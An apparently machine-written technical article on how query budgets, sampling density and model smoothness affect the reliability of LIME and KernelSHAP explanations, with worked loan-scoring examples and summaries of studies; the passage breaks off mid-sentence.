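# Query Budget, Sampling Density and the Reliability of Model-Agnostic Explanations for Smooth and Rugged Models

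## How a local explanation is built from model queries

A local explanation accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as the income on a loan application, a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. Model-agnostic methods compute these numbers without looking inside the model. They alter the input, record the model's output for each altered copy, and fit a second model simple enough to read to the results. The same method can therefore explain a decision tree, a neural network or a commercial language model. Because these methods have little information besides the recorded outputs, the reliability of an explanation depends on how many altered copies the method tried, where it placed them, and how sharply the model's output changes between them.

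Two families of methods dominate practice. One fits a linear approximation to the model near the input. Its standard form is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The other divides the prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Its standard form is KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited the original LIME paper, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

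### Black-box access

Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income, existing debt and years in their current job to estimate their chance of repayment. It gives 48 per cent for an applicant with a high income, heavy debt and a new job, and 60 per cent for a typical applicant. The first applicant wants to know why their score is lower.

An explainer with black-box access can submit any combination of the three feature values and read the number the model returns, but it cannot see the model's formula or internal parameters. Each submission is one query. The query budget, *m*, is the number of queries the explainer makes to explain one prediction. The dimension, *d*, is the number of features that receive a score, which is three here. For text or images, *d* usually counts words or patches of similar pixels, since few readers could use a separate score for every pixel.

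### LIME: a weighted linear fit

LIME starts by making altered copies of the application. In the simplest version for tabular data, it adds random noise to each of the three values, so one copy has a slightly lower income and slightly more debt, and another has ten more years in the job. The neighbourhood is the distribution from which LIME draws these copies. LIME then queries the model on each copy *z* and stores the output *f(z)*.

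Copies far from the applicant carry less information about this prediction, so LIME weights each one by its closeness to the original input *x*:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *D* is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. With σ equal to one standard deviation of the data, a copy one standard deviation away gets a weight of 0.37 and a copy two away gets 0.02.

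Next comes the surrogate, a linear function *g* that stands in for the model near the applicant. LIME picks the *g* that minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

while using at most *K* features. Ribeiro and colleagues do this in two stages. A lasso regression, whose penalty drives weak coefficients to exactly zero, selects the *K* features, and a least-squares fit then sets their coefficients.

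The applicant reads the list of coefficients. With *K* = 2, the surrogate might be 48 + 9 × income − 14 × debt, where income and debt are measured in standard deviations from the applicant's own figures. One more standard deviation of debt would then lower the score by about 14 points. Years in the job has dropped out, either because it hardly affects the model's output around this applicant or because the surrogate was limited to two features. The applicant cannot tell which from the coefficients alone.

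The original paper instead describes the altered copies as masks. A mask has a one or a zero for each feature. A one keeps the feature as it was, and a zero replaces it, for instance by deleting a word or greying out a patch of an image. The surrogate is linear in these ones and zeros. For tables, the LIME software mixes the two descriptions. By default it divides every continuous feature into quarters of the training data, and the surrogate receives only whether a copy falls in the same quarter as the applicant. A coefficient then measures, for example, the effect of being in the top quarter for debt, not the effect of slightly more debt. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) turns this binning off for a comparison on census income data, and each LIME coefficient there is a local slope per standard deviation.

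### The Shapley value: eight masks for three features

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players. For an explanation, the players are the features, and the winnings *v(S)* of a group *S* are the model's output when the features in *S* keep the applicant's values and the rest take baseline values, here those of the typical applicant. The score of feature *i* is

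$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *N* is the set of all *d* features. The bracket is the change in output when feature *i* joins the group *S*, and the fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Three features give eight masks. Suppose that the bank's model returns these outputs:

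| Features that keep the applicant's values | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 60 |
| income | 72 |
| debt | 36 |
| job | 54 |
| income, debt | 60 |
| income, job | 66 |
| debt, job | 18 |
| income, debt, job | 48 |

Income adds 12 points when it comes first (60 to 72), 24 when only debt is already in place (36 to 60), 12 when only the job is in place (54 to 66), and 30 when both are (18 to 48). The formula gives these four changes the weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so income's score is 4 + 4 + 2 + 10 = 20. The same calculation gives −22 for debt and −10 for the job. The three scores add up to −12, which is the applicant's 48 minus the typical 60.

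Lundberg and Lee call that last property local accuracy. They drew on older results in game theory to show that the Shapley value is the only additive scoring that combines it with two other properties: a feature already missing from the input scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every group. This is a strong argument for the Shapley value as a target, but computing it exactly is hard because the sum runs over every group. Ten features have 1,024 masks, and forty have about a trillion.

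### KernelSHAP: the same scores from a regression

KernelSHAP gets round the sum by fitting a linear surrogate to masks, much as LIME does, with weights that make the fitted coefficients equal to the Shapley values. For a mask *z′* that keeps |*z′*| features, the weight is

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

The empty mask and the full mask get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at the typical applicant and at the real one. In the loan example, the other six masks each get a weight of 1/3, and the least-squares solution is again 20, −22 and −10. The surrogate is inaccurate for some masks (for income alone it gives 80, where the model returned 72), but its coefficients are the exact Shapley values. With more features, the weights become very unequal. With ten, a mask that keeps one feature gets seventy times the weight of a mask that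 keeps five.

KernelSHAP saves queries by solving the regression on a sample of the masks instead of all of them, so the scores depend on which masks are sampled. Suppose that, besides the two forced masks, the explainer queries only income alone and debt alone. The scores are then 12, −24 and 0, and the new job seems to have no effect. If it queries job alone and debt with job instead, the scores are 30, −36 and −6. Lundberg and Lee tested the approach on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100, with 200 repeated estimates at each query budget. The regression reached a given accuracy with fewer queries than a method that samples each feature's contributions separately.

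### Two sampling spaces and the density of queries

LIME with noisy copies and KernelSHAP query the model on different kinds of input. Noise can change a feature by any amount, so an applicant's debt might be one per cent lower or half as large. KernelSHAP's masks set debt to either the applicant's own value or the baseline's, with nothing in between. Patel describes a KernelSHAP input as a splice of two rows of data, with some columns from the person being explained and the rest from a background person. A method that draws only splices therefore gathers no direct evidence about small changes. Drawing only small changes also leaves a gap, because no query directly tests what happens when a feature returns to its typical value.

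The splice also affects the number of queries. KernelSHAP commonly fills the gaps from a set of real background rows, instead of one typical applicant, and averages the output over them. Each mask then requires one query per row, so the number of queries can be many times the number of masks. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) sampled 400 masks for each shipment they explained and used 25 background rows, which makes 10,000 queries per prediction and 120 million for the whole study.

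Sampling density is the number of queries that fall in a region of given size around the explained input. For a fixed query budget in a continuous space, it falls sharply as the number of features grows. An even grid of 5,000 queries would give three features 17 distinct values each, ten features barely more than two, and thirteen features fewer than two. With masks, the same 5,000 queries could cover every combination of ten features several times over, but only half a per cent of the combinations for twenty.

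Where the queries fall matters as well as how many there are. With binning turned off, the LIME software by default draws continuous values from a normal distribution centred on the mean of the training data, though a separate option centres it on the input being explained. Under the default, if an applicant has average debt, about 3,400 of 5,000 draws land within one standard deviation of that debt. If the applicant's debt is three standard deviations above the mean, only about 110 do. The unusual applicant may have more reason to ask for an explanation, but gets one based on far less local evidence from the same query budget.

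### Why queries are scarce

The running time of an explanation is roughly the number of queries times the time per query. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), on bank forecasting models, estimates KernelSHAP's running time as the number of masks times the duration of one forecast run, and notes that trying every mask may remain preferable when the inputs form only a few large blocks. The time per query varies widely between models. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees on a laptop in under three seconds, with 5,000 queries, but an image network took them about ten minutes. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns large pre-trained networks for tables, KernelSHAP still took 610 seconds on average, against 0.06 seconds for an explainer built into the network.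 The comparison left out tables with many features because KernelSHAP would have needed too much computation.

Explaining many predictions can take a long time even when each explanation is fast. Patel needed about 2.5 seconds for each KernelSHAP explanation, and the test set had 16,281 people. Explaining the whole set under nine experimental conditions, with three repeats each, would have taken nearly thirteen days of computing, so the study explained predictions for only 120 people.

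Each query to a commercial language model also costs money. *Explanation-Guided Evolution of LLM-driven Feature Engineering* (2026) lists Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the cheaper models, at 10 US cents per million input tokens (fragments of words) and 50 cents per million output tokens. At those prices, an explanation built from 5,000 queries, each with 1,000 tokens of input and a ten-token answer, costs about 53 cents. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the cost rises to about 5.50 dollars per explanation, or about 55,000 dollars for 10,000 explanations.

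Providers and users also limit how many requests run at once. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affected whether a language model answered exam questions correctly. With 285 questions and 200 masks for each, one model needed 57,000 calls, and the full five-model study needed about 1.4 million. The example command in the paper's guide allows ten requests at a time. At two seconds per call, one model would take more than three hours. Malmqvist defends 200 masks as a compromise that gives estimates precise enough to find the strongest adjectives but noisier for those in the middle of the ranking.

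### Default budgets and budgets in recent studies

Many users never choose a budget, because the software supplies one. LIME takes 5,000 samples for tables and text and 1,000 for images. KernelSHAP's automatic setting in the SHAP package is 2*d* + 2,048 masks, which covers every possible mask for up to eleven features, about half of them for twelve, and one in five hundred for twenty. Since version 0.47, released in March 2025 (SHAP *Release notes*, 2026), KernelSHAP has also selected only ten features by default. The package's permutation method switches the features over one by one in random order and then back. Its older interface runs ten of these cycles, each with 2(*d* + 1) masks. The R package kernelshap computes exact values for up to eight features and uses 200 background rows, or about 51,000 queries at eight features.

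KernelSHAP's default query count grows quickly once background rows are included. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used 100 background rows. With 20 features, the automatic setting would then need about 209,000 queries to explain one prediction, while LIME's default stays at 5,000. Studies that compare the two methods at their usual settings therefore often give them very different query budgets, as Patel acknowledges. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) gave both methods the same small number of samples.

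| Study and method | Features | Samples per prediction | Background rows | Queries per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, KernelSHAP | 12 | 1,500 masks | 40 | 60,000 |
| Patel, LIME | 12 | 5,000 noisy copies | none | 5,000 |
| Balfaqih and Arief, KernelSHAP | 47 | 400 masks | 25 | 10,000 |
| Balfaqih and Arief, LIME | 47 | 1,000 noisy copies | none | 1,000 |
| Malmqvist, KernelSHAP | 100 | 200 masks | none | 200 |
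| Pereira and colleagues, LIME | 4 to 1,776 | 200 noisy copies | none | 200 |
| Pereira and colleagues, KernelSHAP | 4 to 1,776 | 200 masks | one baseline | 200 |

The query budgets in these studies do not rise with the number of features. Patel used 5,000 queries per LIME explanation on 12 features, more than 400 for each coefficient. Malmqvist used two per coefficient. Of their 32 datasets, Pereira and colleagues had to estimate at least 1,776 coefficients from 200 queries on the one with the most features, almost nine coefficients per query.

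## What makes a sampled explanation reliable

Whether 200 queries are enough depends on what the reader wants from the explanation. An applicant may want the same reasons from the bank tomorrow as today. A regulator may want the surrogate to match the bank's model. Two applicants with nearly identical finances may expect nearly identical reasons. Researchers often use "stability" for more than one of these. The survey by Knab and colleagues, for instance, lists explanations that vary between repeated runs and explanations that vary because the input changed slightly under one heading. An explainer can meet one demand and fail the others, so each needs its own definition.

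### Repeatability, fidelity and stability

Repeatability is the agreement between explanations of the same input computed with different random queries. To measure it, an analyst runs the explainer *R* times and averages the similarity over every pair of runs:

$$\text{repeatability}(x) = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{r<s} \mathrm{sim}\big(\hat\phi^{(r)}(x),\, \hat\phi^{(s)}(x)\big)$$

Here $\hat\phi^{(r)}(x)$ is the list of scores from run *r*. The similarity can be the correlation between two rankings or the overlap between their top three features.

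Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's over the neighbourhood. A common measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(z)-g(z))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\,f(z)}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than a constant. Stability is the similarity of the explanations given to similar inputs. One way to measure it is to average the difference between the scores for *x* and the scores for its nearest neighbours in the data.

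Explanations from repeated runs can agree and still be wrong if the runs share a random seed, because the software then draws the same queries every time. In the loan example, one small sample of masks led KernelSHAP to score the new job at 0 instead of −10, and every rerun with that seed repeats the mistake. The definition of repeatability therefore requires different random queries in each run.

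An explanation can be repeatable and stable even when its surrogate has no fidelity. Suppose the model *f(x)* = *x*² is explained at zero, with queries spread evenly on both sides. With enough queries, every run fits an almost flat line, so the explanation is repeatable. Inputs close to zero also get almost flat lines, so it is stable. But the surrogate's *R*² is zero, because a flat line accounts for none of the variation in *x*².

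An explanation can also have high fidelity without being stable. For *f(x)* = |*x*| and a narrow neighbourhood, the surrogate fits perfectly at both −0.1 and 0.1, but its slope is −1 at the first point and +1 at the second. The explanation reverses because the model's slope does, so a more stable explanation would be less accurate. How much stability to expect therefore depends on how smooth the model is.

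An explanation with high fidelity can still change from one run to the next. Suppose the neighbourhood consists of real customers, whose salary and income tax rise almost in step. A surrogate that gives salary a weight of 10 and tax a weight of 0 produces nearly the same outputs as one that gives both a weight of 5. Small random differences between samples determine which of the two a run returns.

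Patel found that LIME's feature rankings changed less when the data was altered than when LIME was rerun on the same data. Replacing exact ages with the midpoints of age bands gave a median rank correlation of at least 0.986 with the original rankings, while two runs on the same data with different seeds reached only 0.944. The runs before and after the age change shared a seed, so much of their sampling error was the same and cancelled out.

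### Three sources of error

Let $\hat\phi_m$ be the score an explainer reports after *m* queries, and $\phi_\infty$ the score it would report after unlimited queries. Let *t* be the property of the model that the method is meant to measure, such as its slope at the input, and *w* the answer the user wants. Then

$$\hat\phi_m - w = \underbrace{(\hat\phi_m - \phi_\infty)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(\phi_\infty - t)}_{\text{misfit error}} + \underbrace{(t - w)}_{\text{wrong question}}$$

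Suppose only the applicant's debt varies, and the bank's model returns 48 − 8*u* − 2.5*u*³ when debt is *u* standard deviations above its present level. LIME draws copies of the applicant with debts spread evenly from two standard deviations below that level to two above, and weights them equally. With unlimited queries, the fitted slope is −14 points per standard deviation. The model's slope at the applicant's actual debt is −8, so the misfit error is −6. The fitted line is steeper because it averages in the model's steeper slopes further from that debt.

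Now suppose the applicant wants to know what paying off two standard deviations of debt would do. The score would rise from 48 to 84, a slope of −18 points per standard deviation. Even a perfect measurement of the local slope would be off by 10. If a run with few queries gives −13, its total error is +5, the sum of +1 from sampling, −6 from misfit and +10 from using the local slope. Because these errors partly cancel, removing only the misfit error would increase the total to +11.

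When KernelSHAP queries every mask, its scores are the exact Shapley values for the chosen baseline, so they contain no misfit error even where the surrogate's outputs differ from the model's. Those values may still not answer the user's question. Impossibility theorems show that, for some questions about a model's behaviour, no score of this type can reliably do better than guessing.

The choice of features can also prevent an explanation from identifying what the model relies on. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME on a network trained to sort a collection of scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. Networks trained on this collection often rely on identification codes printed on the pages. When the features were boxes around pieces of text, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of 60 images. They then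 repeated the test on those 15 images with SLIC, a standard algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. The region containing the code ranked in the top five in only 5 images, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to patches that merge the small code with its background. More queries would measure each patch's score more precisely, but they could not separate the code from the rest of its patch.

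### Why only sampling error shrinks with the query budget

Let *u* be the distance of a query from the explained input along one feature, and let *r* be the gap between the model's output and the line that unlimited queries would give. Putting these into the least-squares formula for a slope, and ignoring the small effect of estimating the intercept, gives

$$\hat\phi_m - \phi_\infty \approx \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m u_j r_j}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m u_j^2}$$

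The denominator settles near *h*², the square of the neighbourhood's width. The numerator is an average of *m* independent terms. Each has a mean of zero, since otherwise tilting the line would improve the fit. The variances of independent terms add up, so the sum has *m* times the variance of one term. Dividing the sum by *m* divides its variance by *m*², which leaves

$$\text{typical sampling error} \approx \frac{\mathrm{sd}(u\,r)}{h^2\sqrt{m}}$$

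In the debt example, the typical error is about 3.2/√*m* points. It is about one point with ten queries and a tenth of a point with a thousand. Each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many queries. BayesLIME, a Bayesian variant of LIME, reports such uncertainty as an interval around each score.

The gap *r* also sets the size of the sampling error. If the model is exactly linear in the neighbourhood, *r* is zero everywhere, and a handful of queries gives the exact slope. The more the model bends between queries, the larger *r* becomes and the more queries it takes to reach a given precision. The model, the neighbourhood and the user's question determine the misfit error of −6 and the 10 points lost to the wrong question, so neither depends on *m*.

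The square-root rule applies to the number of independent draws, and not all of KernelSHAP's queries are independent. Patel's 60,000 queries per prediction reuse the same 40 background rows. If an analyst wants scores relative to the whole population, reducing the error from sampling those 40 people requires more rows, not more masks.

### Early experiments with repeated runs

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built synthetic data for which they knew the correct explanations. Three of eight features split the data into six regions, and in each region three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on these data, ran LIME 100 times at one point in each region, and recorded the three features it selected each time. The selections varied between runs, and in several regions they favoured the features that split the data over those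 that determined the label locally. For one of these regions, cutting LIME's sampling width to a tenth recovered the local features. Rerunning LIME at the original width would not have revealed this bias.

The same study found much better agreement between runs on some real data. LIME picked the same three words in all 100 runs for one newsgroup message. It also picked the same five features, including race and age, in 50 runs on a forest built to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Zhang and colleagues called the COMPAS explanations trustworthy because the runs agreed and LIME picked the same features for two defendants. Their synthetic experiment gives reason to doubt this, because it showed that LIME can favour features that matter across the whole dataset over those that matter for the individual case.

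In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) compared LIME's default explanation for text, which uses 5,000 samples, with explanations from 1,000 to 10,000 samples under two seeds. They measured similarity with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to agreement near the top of a ranking. The mean overlap ranged from 0.67 for the language model BERT on film reviews to 0.82 for a simpler network on another dataset. They considered this stable enough to use 5,000 samples as their reference, though they tested only one arbitrary document from each dataset.

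When LIME explains an image, a segment can count as evidence for a class in one run and against it in another. In *SLICE* (2024), Bora, Terhörst and colleagues ran LIME 20 times on each of 100 photographs with two image networks and used entropy to measure how much each segment's sign varied. A segment whose sign never changes scores 0, one that is positive in half the runs scores 1, and one that is positive in 19 of 20 scores about 0.29. Their method, SLICE, removes the segments whose sign is unstable and blurs hidden segments instead of blacking them out. It was much more consistent than LIME, and blurring alone achieved most of the gain. But blurring is a milder alteration than blacking out, so the scores measure the effect of a different change to the image. SLICE also leaves out segments with an unstable sign that may matter a great deal in combination with others.

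### Measurements from 2026

Telnoff and colleagues varied the number of queries from 100 to 8,000 and changed how LIME divided each page into features. Repeatability rose with the number of queries and fell with the number of features.

| How LIME divided the page | Repeatability (rank correlation) | Fidelity (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 |
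| SLIC patches | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |
| Quickshift patches | 0.432 | 0.389 |

SLIC's scores were far more repeatable than those from Quickshift, another algorithm for grouping pixels, but its surrogates matched the network less well. A user who chose between the two by rerunning LIME would have picked SLIC despite its lower fidelity.

On census data, Patel found a median rank correlation between repeats of 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Age's share of the total score varied about five times as much between LIME runs as between KernelSHAP runs. But KernelSHAP had twelve times as many queries. If all of them counted as independent draws, the difference in budget alone would account for a factor of about 3.5 in that fivefold gap, by the square-root rule. Although LIME's rank correlation was high, its fidelity was modest, with a median *R*²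 of 0.545.

Patel used the variation between repeats as a baseline for judging other changes. Grouping ages into bands changed KernelSHAP's score for age by more than this variation in all six versions of the test, but it did so for LIME's score in only two. Without the repeats, a reader could have attributed LIME's other four changes to the age bands, even though rerunning LIME changes the score at least as much.

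KernelSHAP did much worse in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which explained each prediction five times, drawing 100 new background rows each time. With a neural network on a ten-feature credit dataset, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9 per cent of comparisons. Each explanation used about 102,000 queries, enough to cover every mask, so the differences probably came mostly from the choice of background rows. On two smaller datasets, the most important feature stayed the same in 96 to 97 per cent of runs.

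The result also depended on how Hwang and colleagues measured agreement. They checked whether the difference between two runs exceeded a reference level from randomly generated scores or rankings. Practically no pair of runs on the credit data exceeded it when they used the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores, but 10 to 65 per cent did when they used the overlap between the top three features, depending on the model and on how they drew the background. A tiny change can reorder features with similar scores, so a bank that tells applicants their top three reasons needs to measure agreement on the top three.

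A popular way to make KernelSHAP's scores repeatable is to use cluster centres that summarise the training data as the background, instead of randomly sampled rows. Repeated runs then agreed closely. But for a decision tree, 89 per cent of the resulting top-three lists differed from those based on the full training data by more than the reference level, compared with 6 per cent when rows were drawn randomly. Hwang and colleagues point out that a different background defines a different set of Shapley values, so these explanations may be accurate for values other than the ones the user wanted.

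### Buying steadiness with bias

Some methods are designed to make explanations steadier. In 2023, Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues introduced one, LINEX, in *Locally Invariant Explanations*. It makes the same queries as LIME but resamples the results into two sets and fits a linear surrogate to each, adjusting each fit in response to the other. If the features vary independently and the limits on the coefficients are loose enough, LINEX gives a feature a score of zero when the two sets give its effect opposite signs, and otherwise reports the effect closer to zero. For example, effects of 4 and 6 become 4, and effects of 4 and −1 become 0.

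This rule pulls every score towards zero. If each fit scatters around the right value with a standard deviation of *s*, the smaller of two positive effects is on average 0.56*s* too low. More queries reduce *s* and this bias when both sets of queries come from the same neighbourhood, but the bias can persist when the neighbourhoods differ in width. In one of the paper's synthetic examples, a feature's effect was −0.033 in a narrow neighbourhood and 0.084 in a wide one, and LINEX reported zero.

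In experiments, LINEX made explanations more consistent between neighbouring inputs, but its surrogate was not always more accurate. On a small dataset of iris flowers, LINEX cut the average difference between neighbouring explanations from 0.319 to 0.044, and its surrogate matched the model slightly better than LIME's. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, LINEX was compared with MeLIME, a LIME variant that trains a generator to make realistic altered copies. LINEX's explanations differed less between neighbouring pictures (0.002 against 0.007), but its surrogate's average error was 0.100, against 0.001 for MeLIME.

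Dhurandhar and colleagues reply that MeLIME may be overfitting. Its error of 0.001 measures only how well the surrogate matches the network at the explained picture. When they applied each surrogate to neighbouring pictures, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.304 for LINEX and 0.277 for MeLIME. They also blanked out the pixels that each method ranked highest, and LINEX's choices changed the network's predictions more. They concede that LINEX may ignore sensitive features near the boundary between two classes, but describe such cases as rare. In six such pictures, blanking MeLIME's top pixels changed the predicted class, for example from sneaker to sandal, while blanking LINEX's did not.

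The reply is a good argument that LINEX finds pixels that matter to the network, but it does not remove the bias. The concession applies to an important group of users, those close to a class boundary. An applicant just below a bank's cut-off is in this group, and has the most to gain from learning which small change would reverse the decision.

### Checking fidelity with fresh queries

An *R*² computed on the same queries used to fit the surrogate can overstate how well the surrogate predicts new outputs. A linear surrogate with 200 features fitted to 1,000 outputs of pure noise will have an *R*² of about 0.2. When there are at least as many coefficients as queries, as in Pereira and colleagues' largest dataset, an unrestricted linear fit can usually match every output exactly, even if it can't predict new ones.

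The remedy is to set the surrogate aside once it is fitted, draw new queries from the same neighbourhood, and average the surrogate's loss on them. For a model that returns probabilities, the loss can be the absolute difference between the two outputs, with the surrogate's output capped at 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how far the average of *m* independent losses between 0 and 1 can stray from the true average:

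$$P\big(|\hat{L} - L| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable chance of failure δ and solving for *m* gives

$$m = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 738 queries, enough to estimate the average loss to within 0.05 with at least 95 per cent confidence. This is about 15 per cent of LIME's default budget for tables. The dimension *d* does not appear in the formula, because each fresh query produces a single loss however many features the surrogate uses. The check therefore needs the same number of queries for three features as for 1,776.

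Greater precision requires many more queries, with ε = 0.01 taking 18,445. Choosing the best of ten surrogates on the same fresh queries also requires more, because all ten estimates must be within ε of their true values at once. Replacing δ with δ/10 to account for this raises the number from 738 to 1,199.

A surrogate with an average loss of 0.05 can still be completely wrong in one-twentieth of the neighbourhood. If the model's output barely changes across the neighbourhood, a constant would also have a low loss, so the surrogate's loss needs to be compared with a constant's. Average loss also doesn't help in choosing between surrogates with nearly the same outputs but different scores, such as the two that divide the credit between salary and income tax.

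## What it means for a prediction function to be smooth or rugged

The number of queries a linear fit needs depends partly on whether the model is smooth or rugged. A smooth model's output changes little between neighbouring queries, while a rugged model's changes a lot. The same model can be smooth at one scale and rugged at another. For example, a bank's score might rise steadily over a $50,000 range of income but jump up and down within any $50 range. Researchers measure smoothness in several ways, and which of two models is smoother can depend on the measure.

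### Slope and curvature

The best-known measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over a region:

$$L = \max_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

In the earlier debt example, the score was 48 − 8*u* − 2.5*u*³ when debt was *u* standard deviations above its present level. Within two standard deviations of that level, the curve is steepest at the ends of the range, where the score falls by 38 points per standard deviation, so *L* is 38. Within half a standard deviation, *L* is just under 10.

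How well a line can approximate a model depends on the model's curvature, the rate at which its slope changes, and not on the size of *L*. The function 100*x* has an *L* of 100, yet a linear surrogate fits it perfectly. If the second derivative never exceeds *M* in size, the output at distance *u* from the explained input lies within *Mu*²/2 of the tangent line. In the debt example, the score is only 0.3 points off the tangent at half a standard deviation, but 20 points off at two standard deviations.

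### Kinks and jumps

Curvature is of little use for measuring how rugged a ReLU network is. ReLU networks are a common type of neural network whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged, so the function they compute is made of linear pieces joined at kinks. Its curvature is zero inside every piece and undefined at the kinks, so researchers often count the pieces instead.

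A network's function can have far more pieces than the network has units. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a network of 3*n* + 4 units that computes a sawtooth with 2^*n* teeth, so 64 units can produce over a million. But adding slight random noise to the network's weights destroyed most of the teeth. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, it reports roughly one piece per unit along a line through the input space. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) also found counts far below the maximum throughout training, even on tasks where more pieces would have helped.

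The average distance from an input to the nearest kink was between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units. If all of an explainer's queries fell within one piece, *d* + 1 well-placed queries would give the exact slope. But keeping them within one piece would require a very narrow neighbourhood, and an even narrower one for a larger network.

Counting pieces ignores how sharply the slope changes between them. The function |*x*| has only two pieces, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1, while a network that imitates a gentle curve might have thousands of pieces, each with almost the same slope as its neighbors. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure the density of kinks near the data and prove that it sets an upper limit on how much the network's output varies there. A low density therefore indicates a smooth network, but a high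 density does not prove that a network is rugged.

Decision trees have jumps instead of kinks. A tree's output is constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is infinite in any region that contains a jump. The size and spacing of the jumps are more informative than either measure. A forest averages many trees, so a jump of 10 points in one tree becomes a jump of 0.1 points in a forest of 100. If such a forest's score falls by 0.1 points each time debt rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation, the scores from queries spread over one standard deviation fall almost on a straight line with a slope of −10, but queries within a thousandth of a standard deviation usually all return the same score.

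### Smoothness for most pairs of inputs

A single jump makes *L* infinite even if few people are near it. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposed a more forgiving requirement, that pairs of realistic inputs that are close together should have similarly close outputs with high probability. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, use this idea in the following form. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant *L* if

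$$P\big(|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \;\big|\; \|x-x'\| \le r\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for two inputs drawn at random from the data.

Suppose applicants' debts are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the score drops by 10 points at a debt of 5 but is otherwise constant. Among pairs of applicants whose debts are within 0.5 of each other, only 2.6 per cent are on opposite sides of the drop. The rest have identical scores, so the model meets the definition for any positive *L* with α = 0.026. This describes the typical applicant well, but not the few next to the drop, for whom a small change in debt matters most.

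### Smoothness over masks

A mask either keeps a feature or removes it, so there are no small steps over which to measure curvature. The counterpart of curvature for masks is the interaction order, which is the largest number of features whose joint effect cannot be split into effects of smaller groups.

The loan example has an interaction order of three. Starting from the typical applicant's 60, income alone adds 12 points, debt alone takes away 24, and the new job alone takes away 6. If their separate effects added up, income and debt together would give 48, but the model returns 60, so the pair has a joint effect of +12. Debt and job have a joint effect of −12, and income and job have none. Added to the starting 60, these effects give the full application a score of 42. The model returns 48, so the remaining +6 is the joint effect of all three features. The Shapley value divides each joint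 effect equally among its members, so income gets 12 + 6 + 2 = 20, as before. If the interaction order is one, there are no joint effects, and a linear surrogate matches the model on every mask.

For models that answer only yes or no, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, use sensitivity, which they describe as a discrete analogue of the Lipschitz constant. The sensitivity at an input is the number of features that can each flip the answer when changed alone, and the model's sensitivity is the highest sensitivity at any input. Suppose the bank approves scores of at least 50, so it refuses the applicant, who scores 48. Replacing either the debt or the job with its typical value would lead to approval, but replacing the income would not. The sensitivity there is therefore two, and no other mask has a higher sensitivity.

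Low sensitivity means that small random changes rarely flip the answer. With a sensitivity of two, changing a random tenth of the features flips the answer with a probability of at most about 0.2. Hao Huang proved in 2019 that, for features with two possible values, the interaction order is never more than the square of the sensitivity. A model with a sensitivity of three therefore has no joint effects among more than nine features, even if it has a thousand. Sensitivity also affects how many queries it takes to find the smallest change that reverses a decision.

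### The ripple and the product

Whether a model is smooth depends on which inputs the explainer queries. Consider the ripple function,

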